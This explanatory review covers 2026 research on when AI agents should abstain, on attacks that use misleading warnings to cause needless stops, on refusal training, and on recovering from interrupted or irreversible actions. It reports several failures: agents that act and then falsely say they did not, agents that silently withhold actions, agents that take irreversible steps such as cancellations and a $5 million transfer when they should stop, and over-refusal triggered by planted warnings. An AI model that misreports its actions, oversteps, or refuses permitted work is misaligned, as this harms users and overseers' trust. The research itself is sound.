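If every task in a test contains a reason to stop, an agent can look safe by quitting every time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task, and the other differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing recipient, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other.

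An agent that always refuses gets every "abstain" version right and every "act" version wrong, so it gets no complete pair right. An agent that always acts also gets none right. If an agent ignores the task and acts at random with probability p, it gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The benchmark reports four measures. *Act accuracy* and *abstain accuracy* are the shares of correct results on each version, and *paired accuracy* is the share of pairs in which both are correct. The *conditioned abstention rate* is the abstain accuracy on pairs whose "act" version the agent completed, so stopping on a task the agent could not do anyway does not count. A program checks whether the agent carried out the critical action, and GPT-5.4 judges its final message.

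Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. Averaged over eight kinds of reason to abstain, some of the results were:

| Model | Act accuracy | Abstain accuracy | Paired accuracy | Conditioned abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |

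The two best models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tie on paired accuracy but make different mistakes. Half the benchmark's tasks call for stopping, but the share may be much smaller in ordinary use. If it were 1 in 100, then over 10,000 tasks Claude Opus 4.7 would correctly stop about 14 more times than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but would fail about 1,390 more of the tasks it should complete. Claude Opus 4.7 would be the better choice only if failing to stop were at least about 100 times as bad as an ordinary failure.

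Models stopped correctly about as often when a task would change something as when it was only a request for information. They did worst when evidence conflicted, with an average paired accuracy of 28%, and best when tools were missing, with 67%. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the evidence for stopping.

Across all the "abstain" versions, the agents stopped and said so in 59.9% of runs. In 19.7% they carried on as if nothing were wrong, and in 17.8% they withheld the action without clearly refusing or asking for clarification. A user who gets no clear message may not realise that the task is unfinished.

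In the remaining 2.6%, the agent acted and then claimed it had not. Liu and colleagues also found that seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have abstained, and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

Language models generated the tasks and the software environments. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% of them well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, and the judge, GPT-5.4, was one of the models tested.

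### Needless stops caused by misleading warnings

A person who wants to block an agent's work may be able to exploit its caution. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested whether misleading warnings make agents stop needlessly, and whether a prompt that stresses caution makes this more likely. The study used 51 task pairs from AgentAbstain for each of three models. It counted the share in which the agent completed the ordinary task but failed it when a misleading warning was present:

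| Model | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 86% |

Gemini 3 Flash completed 96% of the tasks that had no warnings under either prompt, so a test using only those tasks would have missed the problem. The cautious prompt also lowered GPT-5.4's success on these tasks from 88% to 71%, so ordinary failures may explain part of that model's increase. Each condition had only one run per task. Bonagiri and colleagues did not test misleading warnings, so their quit instructions may be less beneficial when someone is trying to stop the agent.

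Xiao also had agents check warnings against reliable records before stopping. On 15 document tasks with misleading warnings, the three models completed between 73% and 100%, compared with 13% to 33% under the cautious prompt. On another set of 16 tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. Checking did not reliably keep agents from disclosing confidential material. The check helps only if the records are independent of the warning.

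### Training agents to stop early

Researchers can also train a model to stop. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a method that makes refusal one of the agent's possible actions. After making a plan, the agent may reason about whether the plan is safe. It then uses a tool, gives its answer or ends the task by refusing.

During training, the agent attempts each task four times. Another language model compares the attempts in pairs and chooses the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 point for each win and 0.5 for each tie. Suppose one attempt refuses a harmful request at once, another stops after a harmful step, and two carry out the whole request. The early refusal wins all three of its comparisons and earns 3 points, the late stop earns 2, and the two completed attempts tie and earn 0.5 each. A score based only on how the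 attempt ended might rate the early and late stops equally.

Agarwal and colleagues tested three small models on pairs of harmful and harmless tasks. The refusal rates before and after training were:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% |

Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly improved at distinguishing harmful tasks from harmless ones. After training, it refused many more harmful tasks and hardly any more harmless ones. Phi-4 had been refusing too many tasks, and after training it accepted more of both kinds. These tests concern malicious requests, so they give little evidence about legitimate tasks that become unwise partway through.

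The training also penalises long turns, which could encourage needless refusals for the same reason that a step penalty sent the robot into the pit. But the penalty applies only to turns longer than 400 tokens (words or parts of words), so the agent can avoid it by writing shorter turns.

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a separate controller to choose between acting, gathering information and calling a person. Ordinary records show only the result of the action an agent took, so they built a dataset that also includes results for the alternatives. Training the controller to rank the alternatives raised a measure of decision quality on this dataset by 0.03 over a simpler method. The gain is small and doesn't show how much harm the controller would prevent in use.

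### A transfer interrupted halfway

Stopping early matters because software can be in an unsafe state even when nothing is running. In a safe state, the data are consistent, no earlier request can still take effect unexpectedly, and somebody knows what remains to be done. Suppose an agent has to move 100 from account A to account B by debiting A and then crediting B:

| When the agent stops | Account A | Account B | Total |
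|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debit | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Between the debit and the credit | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| After the credit | 400 | 300 | 700 |

Suppose an agent transfers money by debiting 100 from one account and then crediting it to another. If the agent quits between the two steps, the 100 is missing until somebody notices. The agent needs a fallback that completes or reverses the transfer before it quits.

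An *atomic transaction* prevents the problem by making both changes take effect together or not at all. The database keeps a log of the changes and makes them permanent only when both are ready. If something interrupts the transfer after the debit, the database discards the debit and A still holds 500. This works only if one database holds both accounts or the systems that hold them cooperate in the transaction. An agent that moves money between two unrelated banks usually can't rely on either.

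*Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task. The task's effects become final only if the result meets the required conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls them back or compensates for them.

A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an earlier one. Here, the agent would credit 100 back to A. Database researchers call a long task whose steps have compensating actions a *saga*. If a step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that the software has to find the right compensating action for each tool and the inputs that action needs, such as the number of the payment to refund.

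Compensation can fail too, and it doesn't erase what happened in the meantime. If a rent payment of 450 fell due while A held only 400, the payment may have failed, and returning the 100 does not cancel any late fee the landlord charged.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an earlier state. Restoring it sets A's balance back to 500, which is correct if nothing else has happened since the debit. If the owner then withdrew 50, leaving 350, restoring the checkpoint would still set the balance to 500 and wipe out the withdrawal. A compensating credit of 100 would give the correct balance of 450.

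In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) found the same problem with text files. Restoring a saved copy erased changes somebody had made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions preserved the later changes if they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

A checkpoint may also cover only the agent's own memory. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent's context can always be rolled back, but its effects on the outside world can be only partly reversed. If the agent restores its memory from before the debit but the bank's records stay unchanged, it may debit A again and leave 300.

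*Atomix* (2026) combines retries, compensation and protection against duplicate actions. In simulated retail tasks with a 30% fault rate, it completed 17 of 30 (57%) without leaving errors behind. Of the seven alternatives, one did about as well and the other six succeeded in at most 7% of tasks.

### When the agent doesn't know what happened

An agent transferring money between two accounts may not know whether the debit took place. If the bank debits the first account but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, the agent sees only an error. If it repeats the request, the bank may take the money twice. If it quits, the money may have left the first account without reaching the second.

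*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task with and without an injected fault, to separate the ability to do a task from the ability to recover. In the main experiment, the fault was a lost confirmation after the service had carried out the change. Two small open models completed 84% of tasks without the fault. When the fault was added to the tasks they had completed, they recovered only 47% of the time. Agents that simply retried duplicated the change in 53% of trials.

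The researchers then varied the timing of the fault on four tasks with several steps, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The recovery rates were:

| Method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with a request identifier | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The identifier, called an *idempotency key*, lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out again. Only 3 of the 12 tasks in the wider test used services that supported these keys. When the researchers added support to the services in all 12 tasks, the recovery rate after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%.

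Faults partway through a task, like the missing credit in the transfer, were the hardest to repair. Checking first worked on only one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment in which the agent could see which part was finished. In another, an interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked further changes. An agent may know what went wrong but have no permitted action that repairs it. The percentages are a rough guide at best because they come from only four tasks.

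Checking whether an action happened can also mislead an agent. A bank may correctly report that no transfer has happened while the original request is still on its way. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a controller that keeps track of every state consistent with the evidence. It blocks any action that would cause a new violation in at least one of those states.

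In 58 paired trials with two language models, agents that received both evidence and a planner's advice on the next step completed 30 tasks with adequate evidence of success. Agents that received the evidence without the advice completed 9. The planner had a full list of the ways each service might behave, which an agent using ordinary commercial services would rarely have. If the agent cannot determine from the evidence what happened, it can hand the task to a person, but that person may not respond before the deadline.

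### Actions that cannot be undone

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a complete record of that state, it has permission to restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The last condition fails once somebody has read an email the agent sent, even if the agent can delete the stored copy. It also fails when the agent publishes a document or reveals a password. A bitcoin withdrawal is also irreversible, because only the recipient can send the money back.

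Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes. They labeled 203 of the tools as something other than read-only, and put 115 of those (57%) in the class for actions that are hardest to undo. These labels are drafts. A reviewer working with AI assistance agreed with only 75 of the 148 labels he rated, and chose a more severe class for 67 of the others.

The order of an agent's steps can determine whether it can stop safely. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) observes that an early irreversible action limits every later correction. In the flight example, the agent should confirm a suitable seat is available and book it before cancelling the original booking. If it stops between booking and cancelling, the customer has two bookings rather than none and can cancel one, perhaps for a fee.

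*POLAR* (2026) builds a similar precaution into the agent's software. Before allowing a command, the software looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. Pek and Althoff's driverless car likewise accepts a new plan only if it has a verified way to stop. But a rule that blocked every irreversible command would prevent the agent from sending email. When a task needs an irreversible command, the agent has to check and ask first, and run the command as late in the task as possible.
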